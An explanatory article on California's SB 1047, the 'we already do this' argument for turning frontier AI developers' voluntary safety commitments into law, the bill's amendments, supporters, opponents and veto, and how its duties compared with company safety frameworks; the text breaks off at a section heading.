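# The "We Already Do This" Argument for Turning AI Developers' Safety Practices into Law

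## The bill, the promises and the dispute of 2024

The "we already do this" argument supports turning the voluntary safety practices of AI companies into law. In its simplest form, the argument is that the leading companies say they test their models for catastrophic risk, so a law requiring the tests would require little new of them, and they should explain any opposition to it. The argument became prominent in 2024, when the California legislature debated Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) and the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, used it against critics in the technology industry. They answered that the bill would expose developers to liability, that its standards were vague, that compliance would cost too much and that a state was the wrong regulator. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and signed a narrower successor, SB 53, a year later.

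The companies at issue are frontier developers, which train the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Testing a model for catastrophic risk means finding out whether it could give real help to someone who wants to cause mass harm, or could cause such harm on its own. Testers give the model questions and tasks on subjects such as making biological weapons or breaking into computer networks, and specialists often judge the answers. Careful testers also try retraining the model or removing its safeguards, since users may later do the same. The developer then compares the results with limits it set in advance and decides whether to release the model, add protections or hold it back.

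### The promises

By mid-2024 frontier developers had made three layers of voluntary commitments, that is, public promises to follow practices that no law required of them.

The earliest promises date from 21 July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed on eight commitments with the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September. The companies promised to have both their own staff and outsiders test new models before release for risks including biological, chemical and cyber risks, to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than those then on the market, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation on substantially the same issues came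 into force. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that the federal commitments had "reinforced our existing practices".

The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 went further on what should follow from a bad test result. At a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain, sixteen companies, including xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. It would name the thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep a model under the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy it. (The Seoul Declaration, which OpenAI cited in its letter to Wiener, is a separate agreement among governments.)

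A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing for severe risks and on what it will do if it finds them. Some companies had one before Seoul: Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta and xAI did not publish theirs until 2025. The safety framework is the most detailed of the three layers and the easiest for a company to change, since the company writes it.

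### The bill and its versions

Senator Scott Wiener circulated an outline in September 2023 and introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. From the start he presented it as codification, which means turning an existing practice or promise into a legal duty. In the announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, his office noted that several large developers had made voluntary commitments on cybersecurity and safety evaluations, and described the bill's precautions as in line with the industry's best practices.

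The early bill differed from the one that reached the governor. The February version required a developer to judge, before training a model, whether it could rule out the model having a "hazardous capability", roughly the ability to make a catastrophe much easier to cause. The amended text of 16 April, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), made that judgment optional and renamed it. A developer that could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of such a capability received a "limited duty exemption" from most of the bill. Every other developer had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and certify compliance each year, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

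In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) removed the exemption. The committee's analyst found it confusing to ask for a safety judgment on a model that did not yet exist, and odd to excuse some of the largest models from a bill that treated size as a sign of risk. The committee's amendments also made outside audits mandatory and put the new state office under a board.

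The largest rewrite came in August, after negotiations with Anthropic and others. As Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, reported, the amendments replaced criminal penalties for lying to the government with civil ones and dropped the planned regulatory body. That body was the Frontier Model Division; its supervising board survived. The main changes look like this side by side:

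| | Text of 16 April | Committee version, June | Text sent to the governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations, or similar performance; no cost threshold | Over 10^26 operations and 100 million dollars; also large fine-tuned versions | The same, with a 10-million-dollar threshold for fine-tuned versions |
| What the safety plan had to provide | "Reasonable assurance" against hazardous capabilities or the harm from them | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
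| State body | Frontier Model Division | The Division under a five-member board | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, no Division |
| Yearly compliance paper | Certification under penalty of perjury | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement to the Attorney General, no perjury clause |
| Outside audit | Not compulsory | Compulsory from 2028 | Compulsory every year from 2026 |

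The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) as enrolled in September, applied to anyone who trained a "covered model". Until 2027 that meant a model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than 100 million dollars' worth of computing at market prices. A model made by fine-tuning a covered one (training it further on new data) also counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than 10 million dollars. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds but not the cost thresholds. No public model met the main test in mid-2024. In June the Assembly committee put the most advanced ones at about a tenth of the operation threshold, though by August the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), known as a16z, counted at least three above 3 × 10^25.

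The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition included other harms of comparable gravity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

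Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and adopt a written safety plan, which the bill called a safety and security protocol. The plan set out the developer's testing procedure, its safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown. The developer had to publish the plan with sensitive parts blacked out, show the Attorney General the full text on request, and follow it as written. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. After release, the developer was subject to the yearly audit and the yearly statement, and had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill also prohibited retaliation against employees who took concerns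 to the state, and required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

Many of these duties required developers to take reasonable care, the precaution that negligence law expects of a sensible person or firm in the same position. A court could consider the quality of a developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of similar companies.

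The bill made California's Attorney General responsible for enforcement, with the power to bring civil suits. The heaviest fines were up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or 10 million and 30 million dollars for a model at the 100-million-dollar line. These fines applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Brice gave 50,000 dollars as the penalty for a first violation, but the enrolled text set that figure for cluster operators and auditors. The Attorney General could also seek injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something) even if no harm had occurred. The final bill therefore combined post-harm liability (legal responsibility for damage that has occurred) with some room for pre-harm enforcement (legal action against a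 developer for breaking a rule before any damage occurs). The bill did not apply where federal law preempted, or displaced, it.

### From the Senate vote to the governor's desk

The bill moved through the Senate with little resistance, and the public fight began afterwards. All dates are in 2024.

- 21 May: The Senate passed the bill, by chance on the day of the Seoul commitments. Fortune (2024) gave the vote as 32 to 1.
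- 1 July: Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, wrote to the startup incubator Y Combinator and to a16z. He disputed their account of the bill and pointed out that the large labs had "already publicly committed to perform this safety testing".
- 23 July: Anthropic (2024) sent the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee a letter headed "support if amended", with proposed changes.
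- 2 August: Andreessen Horowitz replied to Wiener with a long legal critique.
- 15 August: The Appropriations Committee passed the bill with amendments, some of them Anthropic's. Members of California's delegation in Congress wrote to Newsom against it the same day.
- 21 August: In a letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) placed the new text "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and judged that its benefits likely outweighed its costs. OpenAI wrote to Wiener in opposition. Wiener answered within the day, in Senator Scott Wiener's office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision and had itself repeatedly committed to the evaluations.
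- 22 August: William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both resigned from OpenAI, published a letter criticizing their former employer's opposition. The legislature made its last amendments to the text on the same day.
- 28 and 29 August: The Assembly passed the bill and the Senate approved the amended version. The Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the votes as 48 to 16 and 30 to 9.
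- 9 September: The bill reached the governor, according to the legislative tracker LegiScan's *Bill Texts*.
- 29 September: Newsom vetoed it.

### Who took which side

The bill split both the industry and the Democratic Party. Some startup founders and the owner of one frontier developer supported it. Several prominent Democrats in Congress opposed it, even though a senator from their own party had introduced it.

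In favor:

- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, advocacy groups, sponsored the bill.
- Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, pioneers of modern AI, wrote in support with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell; Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation".
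- Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains frontier models, posted on 26 August that California should probably pass it.
- Saunders and Kokotajlo supported it as former OpenAI employees.
- John Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had led the Pentagon's AI center, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, endorsed it on national security grounds.
- SEIU California, a labor union body, and research groups such as Redwood Research and FAR AI registered support with the Assembly committee in June.

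In between:

- Anthropic moved from "support if amended" to a guarded favorable judgment, and told Newsom that it was "not certain".
- The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, registered in June as supporting the bill if amended.
- Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which build or host open-source software and models, supported its goals but asked for changes to protect open-source developers.

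Against:

- OpenAI opposed it and asked for federal rules instead.
- Google sent Wiener a letter of concern, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.
- Meta did the same, and warned that the bill could make California unfavorable to AI development.
- Andreessen Horowitz ran a website against the bill, as Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported.
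- Y Combinator organized a letter of startups against it.
- The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress led the trade associations that registered opposition in June.
- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) asked for a veto on 22 August.
- NVCA (2024), the National Venture Capital Association, asked for one on 12 September.
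- Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August, and eight members of Congress asked Newsom for a veto a week later.
- Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".
- Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in an op-ed that it would hurt smaller developers.

The August amendments did not win over the bill's critics in Congress. In a letter to the Assembly speaker on 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

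### The veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mostly to which models the bill covered. The bill selected them by the cost and computing power of their training, but he wrote that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. As he read it, the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions if a large system performed them, which could hinder innovation. He wanted rules that were based on empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading, and that could keep pace with the technology.

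Newsom conceded much to the bill's supporters. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and called for clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He rejected the view that the state had no role in addressing the technology's national security implications, and thought that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. This put him at odds with OpenAI, whose main objection was that such rules should be federal. He did not base the veto on developers' liability or vague wording, two of the industry's chief complaints. The veto message does not mention the companies' voluntary commitments, either as a reason to pass the bill or to do without it.

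The bill's sponsors called the veto a setback and said they would keep working on AI safety legislation. The legislature did not override the veto.

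## The argument step by step

Supporters of SB 1047 seldom spelled the argument out. It usually took up a sentence or two of a letter or press release. When the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign policy think tank, summarized the debate, it gave this part of the supporters' case in a clause: the bill was "merely formalizing voluntary commitments already agreed to by most developers". Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

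1. Frontier developers say that they already test their models for catastrophic risk.
2. The bill requires only that.
3. So obeying the bill would add little to their burden.
4. A company that means to keep up a practice has no good reason to refuse a legal duty to keep it up.
5. So a company that refuses the duty casts doubt on its promise.

Steps 3 and 5 are conclusions, and a person can accept the one about burden without accepting the one about doubt, as Wiener mostly did.

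### What supporters said at each step

To support step 1, Wiener wrote in his July letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, that AI labs had already agreed to safety measures under the White House commitments. He added that the models then available to the public had been tested for highly hazardous capabilities. These are separate claims, since a company can promise to test and not do it, or test without having promised. The analyst for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was more careful, describing the bill's risk assessments as broadly in line with procedures that developers "already claim to implement". Anthropic told the Assembly that it had put its Responsible Scaling Policy into practice, applying it to two major product launches by July 2024.

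Wiener stated step 2 most strongly on 21 August, in his reply to OpenAI. According to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, he said the bill held the large labs to "what they've already committed to doing", meaning checking their biggest models for catastrophic risk. In *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, his office's announcement of the bill's final passage, he called it a measure that "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made".

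Others made a less absolute claim, as Wiener had in July when he listed testing alongside "other basic safety precautions" such as being able to shut a model down. The former OpenAI employees Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) wrote in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* that developers had "already largely agreed to" the requirements. In their view, the main difference was that developers would have to show the public that they were keeping their commitments, and would be held accountable if they were not. That is a large exception to the word "only". With it included, step 2 claims that developers would have to change little about what they did, but would have to prove that they were doing it.

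Wiener called the bill a "light touch" approach, and the Assembly committee's analyst wrote that its requirements "are not onerous". The analyst reasoned that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million, that developers claimed to follow similar procedures already, and that they needed to be able to shut down only the models they controlled. Anthropic called its own policy a reasonable burden for any company able to train such a model. After the August amendments, Anthropic judged that the bill likely presented "a feasible compliance burden" for companies like it.

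Step 3 follows from step 2 only if a rule is no more burdensome than the conduct it requires. A developer that already runs the tests may still have to pay lawyers, keep records for an auditor and face the risk of a lawsuit. Wiener therefore needed a separate reply about lawsuits. He said that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under existing tort law, the law on compensation for harm, whereas only the Attorney General could sue under SB 1047.

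No supporter argued for step 4 at length, but the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig implied it with a question. In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, Lessig (2024) observed that every company building models of this size would say it had already adopted safety protocols, and asked, "So then, why the opposition?" He answered that the bill added ways to check whether the protocols were robust and whether companies followed them, chiefly outside audits and whistleblower protections. On his account, companies opposed the bill to keep safety optional.

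Anthropic's position in July 2024 is a counterexample to step 4 as stated. The company followed the practice, found it bearable, and still told the Assembly that it would not support the bill as drafted. It objected to enforcing rules about the content of safety plans before any harm had occurred, in a field where nobody yet knew the best practices. It cited its own experience, in which its leaders had spent months drafting their policy and the first attempt to apply it to a product launch "uncovered many ambiguities".

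But Anthropic did propose a law requiring each developer to publish a safety plan and be honest about following it. The developer would decide what the plan contained. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew the same distinction that November. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024), he said that testing had to be mandatory, "but we also need to be really careful about how we do it".

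So step 4 holds only in a narrower form: a sincere company has no good reason to refuse a duty that adds nothing it could reasonably fear. The argument then depends mostly on step 2 and on what the bill added to the existing practice.

Saunders and Kokotajlo drew the conclusion in step 5 explicitly. They wrote that OpenAI was opposing requirements that it claimed, for the most part, to follow voluntarily, "raising questions about the strength of those commitments". They had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely, so its opposition confirmed their doubts. After the veto, Aguirre (2024), the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, went further. He wrote that the only reasonable interpretation of the lobbying was that the companies believed they should be "accountable to no one". OpenAI told Business Insider that it strongly disagreed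 with the former employees' "mischaracterization of our position".

Senator Scott Wiener was milder than the former employees, who drew a conclusion about a company's character. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, he called the labs' commitments "admirable" but complained that they were not enforceable, and he concluded that a law was needed.

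### Four claims that run together

Someone who says "they already do this" may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another.

**The law is cheap to comply with.** This step relies on steps 1 to 3 and assumes nothing about anyone's motives. But step 1 must be true of what companies do, not just what they have announced. A company that had promised to test but never started would have to build a testing program from nothing, which could be expensive.

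**The opponents are inconsistent.** Saunders and Kokotajlo made this claim about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He had called for government intervention before Congress and said that the company would "aggressively support all regulation", but he then opposed the bill. The claim depends on whether he opposed the same thing he had asked for, regardless of what the law would cost. OpenAI's answer was that it wanted federal regulation. The charge of breaking promises also applies only to those who made them. Wiener addressed his July letter to two investors, Y Combinator and a16z, and neither had signed the White House or Seoul commitments. Even if the bill's critics contradict themselves, that does not show that the bill is good.

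**The law would bind rivals that do less.** In its August letter to Newsom, Anthropic pointed out that some companies had not adopted safety frameworks, that others had been vague about theirs, and that nothing prevented a company from making misleading statements about its tests. Wiener wrote in July that he did not want to rely on voluntary commitments because they "may shift and change as companies change leadership and face new competitive pressures".

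Neither point depends on anyone, including the bill's opponents, acting in bad faith. Suppose two developers both want to spend two months testing each new model. If one suspects that the other will release early, it may cut its own tests short to keep its customers, even though both would have preferred to test. A law that binds both removes the reason for that suspicion. The claim holds as long as the law covers the rivals and testing is burdensome enough to tempt someone to skip it. Anthropic (2025) gave this reason for endorsing SB 53, the successor bill, writing that without it labs could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programs in order to compete. Senator Scott Wiener's office made a similar case in *What They Are Saying*, writing that the bill turned voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field".

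This claim is in some tension with the claim that the law is cheap, because no rival would skip testing if it cost nothing. Both claims can be true only if the law costs little for companies that already test and a lot for those that do not, which is roughly what its supporters wanted.

**Opposition is evidence about sincerity.** This claim needs the most support of the four, because it depends on all five steps and on a comparison between sincere and insincere companies. Opposition counts against a company only to the extent that an insincere company would have been more likely to oppose the bill than a sincere one, so it shows little if many sincere companies would also have opposed it.

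### The mirror argument

Opponents could use the same facts to argue against a new statute. If developers already take the precautions and the law already prohibits the harms, the statute would add little and California does not need it.

OpenAI came close to this in its letter to Wiener. Under a heading about existing federal efforts, it cited the voluntary commitments as a framework to "standardize and formalize safety efforts across the industry". (OpenAI wrote in this passage that it had "signed on to" President Biden's executive order on AI, but companies do not sign executive orders. It had joined the separate voluntary commitments made three months before the order, as the same letter explains elsewhere.) OpenAI used the commitments to argue that the federal government was already at work and that a state should leave the matter to it, not that AI needed no law.

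The trade associations made similar arguments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements "premature" and said they would duplicate federal efforts. Before the vote, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and its allies sent Assembly members a *Floor Alert* (2024) that cited the White House commitments many of their members had signed as evidence of support for a national approach.

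Andreessen Horowitz wrote that existing law made the bill unnecessary, because federal statutes already made it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. Repeating those prohibitions for AI would bring "little marginal benefit". This is the weaker half of the mirror argument, because the statutes punish the person who builds the weapon but do not require a model's developer to find out beforehand whether the model would help. The firm also argued at length that the bill would create civil liability well beyond existing tort law. If so, the bill would not simply duplicate existing law.

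A similar difficulty affects anyone who says both that developers already do what the bill requires and that the bill would be ruinous. The *Floor Alert* predicted a "potentially devastating impact on the entire AI ecosystem". If companies already do what the bill requires, the devastation has to come from something else in the bill. The coalition named other sources, including liability for what third parties do with a model, and whether those objections are sound does not depend on the mirror argument.

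Supporters have the reverse problem, because they need to show that the bill is easy to obey and still worth passing. Lessig himself asked why the law should mandate what companies are already doing, and he gave two reasons. People within the industry had said that existing guidelines were often inadequate, and whistleblowers had revealed that some companies were not following their own protocols. Both are good reasons for a law, but they weaken step 1. If a company is not following its protocol, then it does not "already do this", and the law will not be easy for it to obey. Wiener's reason, that promises may change with new leadership or competition, is safer for supporters because it holds even if every company tests faithfully today.

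### A borrower and a note

To test both arguments, suppose a man borrows 1,000 dollars from a neighbor and promises to repay it by June. The neighbor writes down the sum and the date and asks him to sign, but he refuses. If he means to repay the money, he loses nothing by signing, so his refusal gives the neighbor some reason to worry. Step 4 is most convincing in a case like this, because the note contains only what he has already promised.

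Now suppose the note also makes him responsible for what his brother does with the money, requires him to take "reasonable care" with his finances until June, and lets an accountant inspect his books. An honest man might well refuse to sign that. He might cross out the extra clauses and offer to sign the rest, much as Anthropic did in July. Or he might say he will sign only a note from the bank, which is close to OpenAI's position on federal law. The neighbor could then learn more from what he does when the bank's note arrives.

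The man may also make the mirror argument, that he always pays his debts and so no note is needed. His record may be excellent, but the neighbor wants the note in case the man loses his job or his heirs dispute the debt. A better reply is that a court may enforce a spoken promise to repay, in which case the note would serve mainly as proof. Brookings, a Washington think tank, published a commentary with a similar argument about SB 1047, that developers already owed reasonable care under tort law and the bill largely clarified what that meant for frontier models.

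The comparison is imperfect, because the developers had received no loan from California and had made their promises to others. But the companies that signed the White House commitments intended them to last only until regulation took over, as if the borrower had agreed that a handshake would do until someone drew up a note. At Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, Amodei described policies like Anthropic's as "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it", according to Anthropic's published text. A company that has said this cannot easily argue that its policy makes regulation unnecessary.

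### Practice, promise and duty

Much of the confusion in the dispute comes from treating practices, promises and duties as the same thing. A practice is what a company does, and the company can stop without telling anyone. A promise gives outsiders something to hold the company to, but a company that breaks one mostly risks embarrassment, and only if someone notices. A duty exists when the law requires the conduct and someone outside the company can impose a penalty. The three can overlap, but any one of them can exist without the others.

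A 2026 case shows what can change when a promise becomes a legal duty. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. By then SB 53, California's frontier AI law, had made developers legally answerable for the commitments in their safety frameworks, so a violation could have exposed the company to millions of dollars in fines, as Fortune (2026) reported. Two years earlier, the same accusation could not have led to a fine under SB 53. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

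The "main difference" Saunders and Kokotajlo see between a promise and a law combines proof with penalties, but a promise can have proof without penalties. In 2026 Senator Scott Wiener and two other state lawmakers called on AI companies to agree to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Wiener's office, proposed an "independently verified agreement". Outside checks would let the public find out about a broken promise, but would not by themselves make breaking it illegal.

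### Which step each objection attacks

The industry's main objections to SB 1047 do not all attack the same step:

- The liability objection is aimed at steps 2 and 4. A developer that tests faithfully may still be afraid of a lawsuit if someone misuses its model, and testing voluntarily does not carry the bill's penalties.
- The objection to vague standards is aimed mainly at step 4. A company cannot safely accept a duty to continue its practice if it cannot tell whether a court would find the practice good enough.
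- The cost objection is aimed at step 3, and at step 2 where the cost comes from requirements that companies had never promised to meet.
- The objection to state regulation can leave steps 1 to 3 alone. A company may be willing to accept a duty from Congress and unwilling to accept the same duty from California, which is a reason to reject step 4.

OpenAI and the trade associations did not dispute step 1. Supporters of the bill, including Lessig and the two former OpenAI employees, raised the doubts about whether companies did what they said.

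## How much of the bill was existing practice

Step 2 of the argument is the claim that SB 1047 required only what developers already did. The bill's final text partly matched what the companies had promised as of August 2024. The leading developers had promised to test their models, write safety plans, protect model weights and hold back models that were too dangerous, but they had promised much less about letting the state, auditors or employees check on them.

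### The promises in detail

The White House commitments were most specific about testing. In *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The tests would cover weapons, cyberattacks, what a model could do with tools, and whether it could copy itself. To protect unreleased weights, the companies would give access only to staff who needed it for their jobs and run a program to detect insider threats. Their public reports on new models would include the safety tests. The commitments do not include audits, a deadline for reporting incidents, a duty to be able to shut a model down, or a promise to hold back a model that tests badly.

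The Seoul promise to hold back models above a company's risk thresholds filled that last gap, but the Seoul text is much weaker on outside checks. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders took part in assessing their models and their adherence to their frameworks. A company could therefore keep the promise by explaining that no outsiders took part.

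The companies' own frameworks added procedures. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomous action. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would develop it further only if it rated high or lower. It would retest a model whenever the model's effective compute (training compute, adjusted for better methods) more than doubled.

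In August 2024 Anthropic was still using the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which committed the company to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. The company also committed to pause training if a model came close to a level of danger for which it did not yet have protections.

Google DeepMind's framework was newer. A critical review, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, describes a plan to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. But Google DeepMind (2024) called the framework "exploratory" and aimed to have it fully in effect by early 2025, so Google was still putting the plan into practice during the fight over SB 1047.

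### Duty by duty

The table compares these promises with the bill's final text. The third column is based on the companies' own reports. "No account" means that neither their frameworks nor Anthropic's letters about the bill describe the practice, though a company may have followed it without saying so.

| Duty in the final bill | Had companies promised it? | Did they report doing it? | What the bill added |
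|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Yes | Yes, OpenAI and Anthropic | Tests that allow for heavier retraining by others |
| Written and published safety plan | Yes | Yes, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Required contents and a legal duty to follow the plan |
| Security for model weights | Yes | In part, Anthropic | Defense against the most capable attackers, where the risk justified it |
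| Ability to shut a model down | In part | No account | A full shutdown, with written conditions for using it |
| No release at unreasonable risk | Yes, with limits that each company set | No occasion reported | A legal standard, which also covered use inside the company |
| Yearly outside audit | OpenAI only, at intervals it chose | No account | A fixed schedule, a wider scope and a published report |
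| Signed compliance statements | No, only internal reports | No account | All of it |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Only general information sharing | No account | The deadline and the duty to tell the state |
| Whistleblower protection | Anthropic only, as an internal channel for later models | No account | Most of it |
| Record keeping | In part, through public reports on tests | In part | Enough detail to repeat the tests, kept for years |
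| Customer checks by cloud providers | No | No account | All of it |

The bill overlaps most with existing practice in testing and written plans. OpenAI's framework listed red-teaming and system cards (public reports on a model's tests and limits) among the things the company already did. OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) later reported that the company had set up the safety advisory group its framework called for. Anthropic had tested a model similar to Claude 2, its leading model in 2023, for biological risks. It had also worked with the Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, to test the model's ability to act on its own.

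The bill's wording was also close to Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the company's policy as "a series of technical and organizational protocols", and the California Legislature defined the bill's safety and security protocol as "documented technical and organizational protocols".

Still, the bill could require more than a company's policy did for the same duty, such as testing what a retrained copy of a model could do. Anthropic's policy considered modifications that cost less than 1 percent of the original training, while the bill made developers consider copies that others had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, or 30 percent of the computing at the bill's threshold. In June the analyst for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety after that much retraining. The final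 text required reasonable care rather than a guarantee, but a developer with Anthropic's policy would probably still have had to widen its tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic also wrote of larger catastrophes, with hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the bill's threshold was $500 million. A cyberattack on the power grid that did a billion dollars of damage would have been a critical harm under the bill but would have fallen far below the companies' figure. This gap may have made little difference to the tests, because the companies set their limits by what a model could do, such as breaking into a well-defended system without human help. The promises were broader than the bill in other respects. OpenAI rated models for persuasion, which the bill did not name as a harm, and the White House signatories promised work on bias and on labeling AI-generated images.

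The bill's bar on release had a good basis in the companies' promises, but this "existing practice" consisted largely of promises they had not yet had to keep. Anthropic had placed Claude 2 below the level at which its stricter rules would begin, and Google DeepMind considered the risks in its framework to be beyond the reach of existing models. The bill's bar also applied to more uses than OpenAI's, which covered only the release of a model to the outside world. The bill would also have prohibited a developer from using a model that posed an unreasonable risk within its own business, for example to write the company's software. Anthropic's rules for more dangerous models already covered internal use.

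On security, Anthropic had promised to protect its current models against opportunistic thieves. For models at the next level of danger, it had promised to keep out most criminal groups and to make theft expensive even for states. The bill named "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded attackers, but it required only protections appropriate to a model's risks. A developer whose covered model proved fairly harmless might have needed little more than Anthropic already provided.

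No company had promised to be able to carry out the full shutdown described in the bill, which meant stopping a model's training and every copy under the developer's control. A company that runs its models on its own servers could presumably do this already. Anthropic had promised to be able to pause training and, for more dangerous future models, to restrict access in an emergency. Much of the extra work would have been deciding in advance when to use such powers.

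The bill's duties to outsiders overlap much less with existing practice. OpenAI had promised independent audits of its risk ratings, but its own advisory group would decide how often. Anthropic mentioned outside audits only in what it called an early guess about models two levels more dangerous than those of 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is closer to the bill, with a section on external review. On incidents, the White House signatories had promised to work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and each other, but set no deadline.

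The customer checks were separate because they applied to whoever operated a large computing cluster. The bill defined this as a cluster that could in theory perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for a covered model, in under twelve days. Google, Amazon and Microsoft had signed the voluntary commitments and were also cloud providers, but a developer that rented its computing would have been the customer being checked.

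### The "safety core"

Anthropic (2024) had made a similar comparison in July, in a letter to the Assembly about the earlier text. It described the bill's safety and security protocols as "broadly similar in spirit" to existing company frameworks, naming its own and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, a smaller AI company. Supporters could fairly cite this, although Anthropic was describing only the protocols, not the whole bill.

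Anthropic called the part of the bill it endorsed the "safety core". Developers should have a safety plan, be honest with the public about how it works, and have an incentive to make it effective. Anthropic thought that most of the opposition came from provisions outside this core, which it put into three groups:

- State enforcement of the plan's contents before any harm had occurred.
- New state agencies and powers to set and enforce standards.
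- Provisions with little effect on catastrophic risk, including price rules for AI models and computing, some labor provisions, and the customer checks, which Anthropic believed duplicated federal requirements.

The August amendments removed the price rules and the Frontier Model Division, and narrowed the state's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. They kept the customer checks and the whistleblower rules that covered contractors. The legislature also kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Anthropic had asked for 15 days, arguing that the shorter deadline would distract the people trying to deal with an incident.

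The safety core is useful for judging step 2, but Anthropic had an interest in how it defined the core, which closely resembled its own policy. Even the core went beyond existing practice, because Anthropic's proposal attached legal consequences to dishonest statements about a plan and to poor plans that contributed to a catastrophe.

### New conduct and new proof

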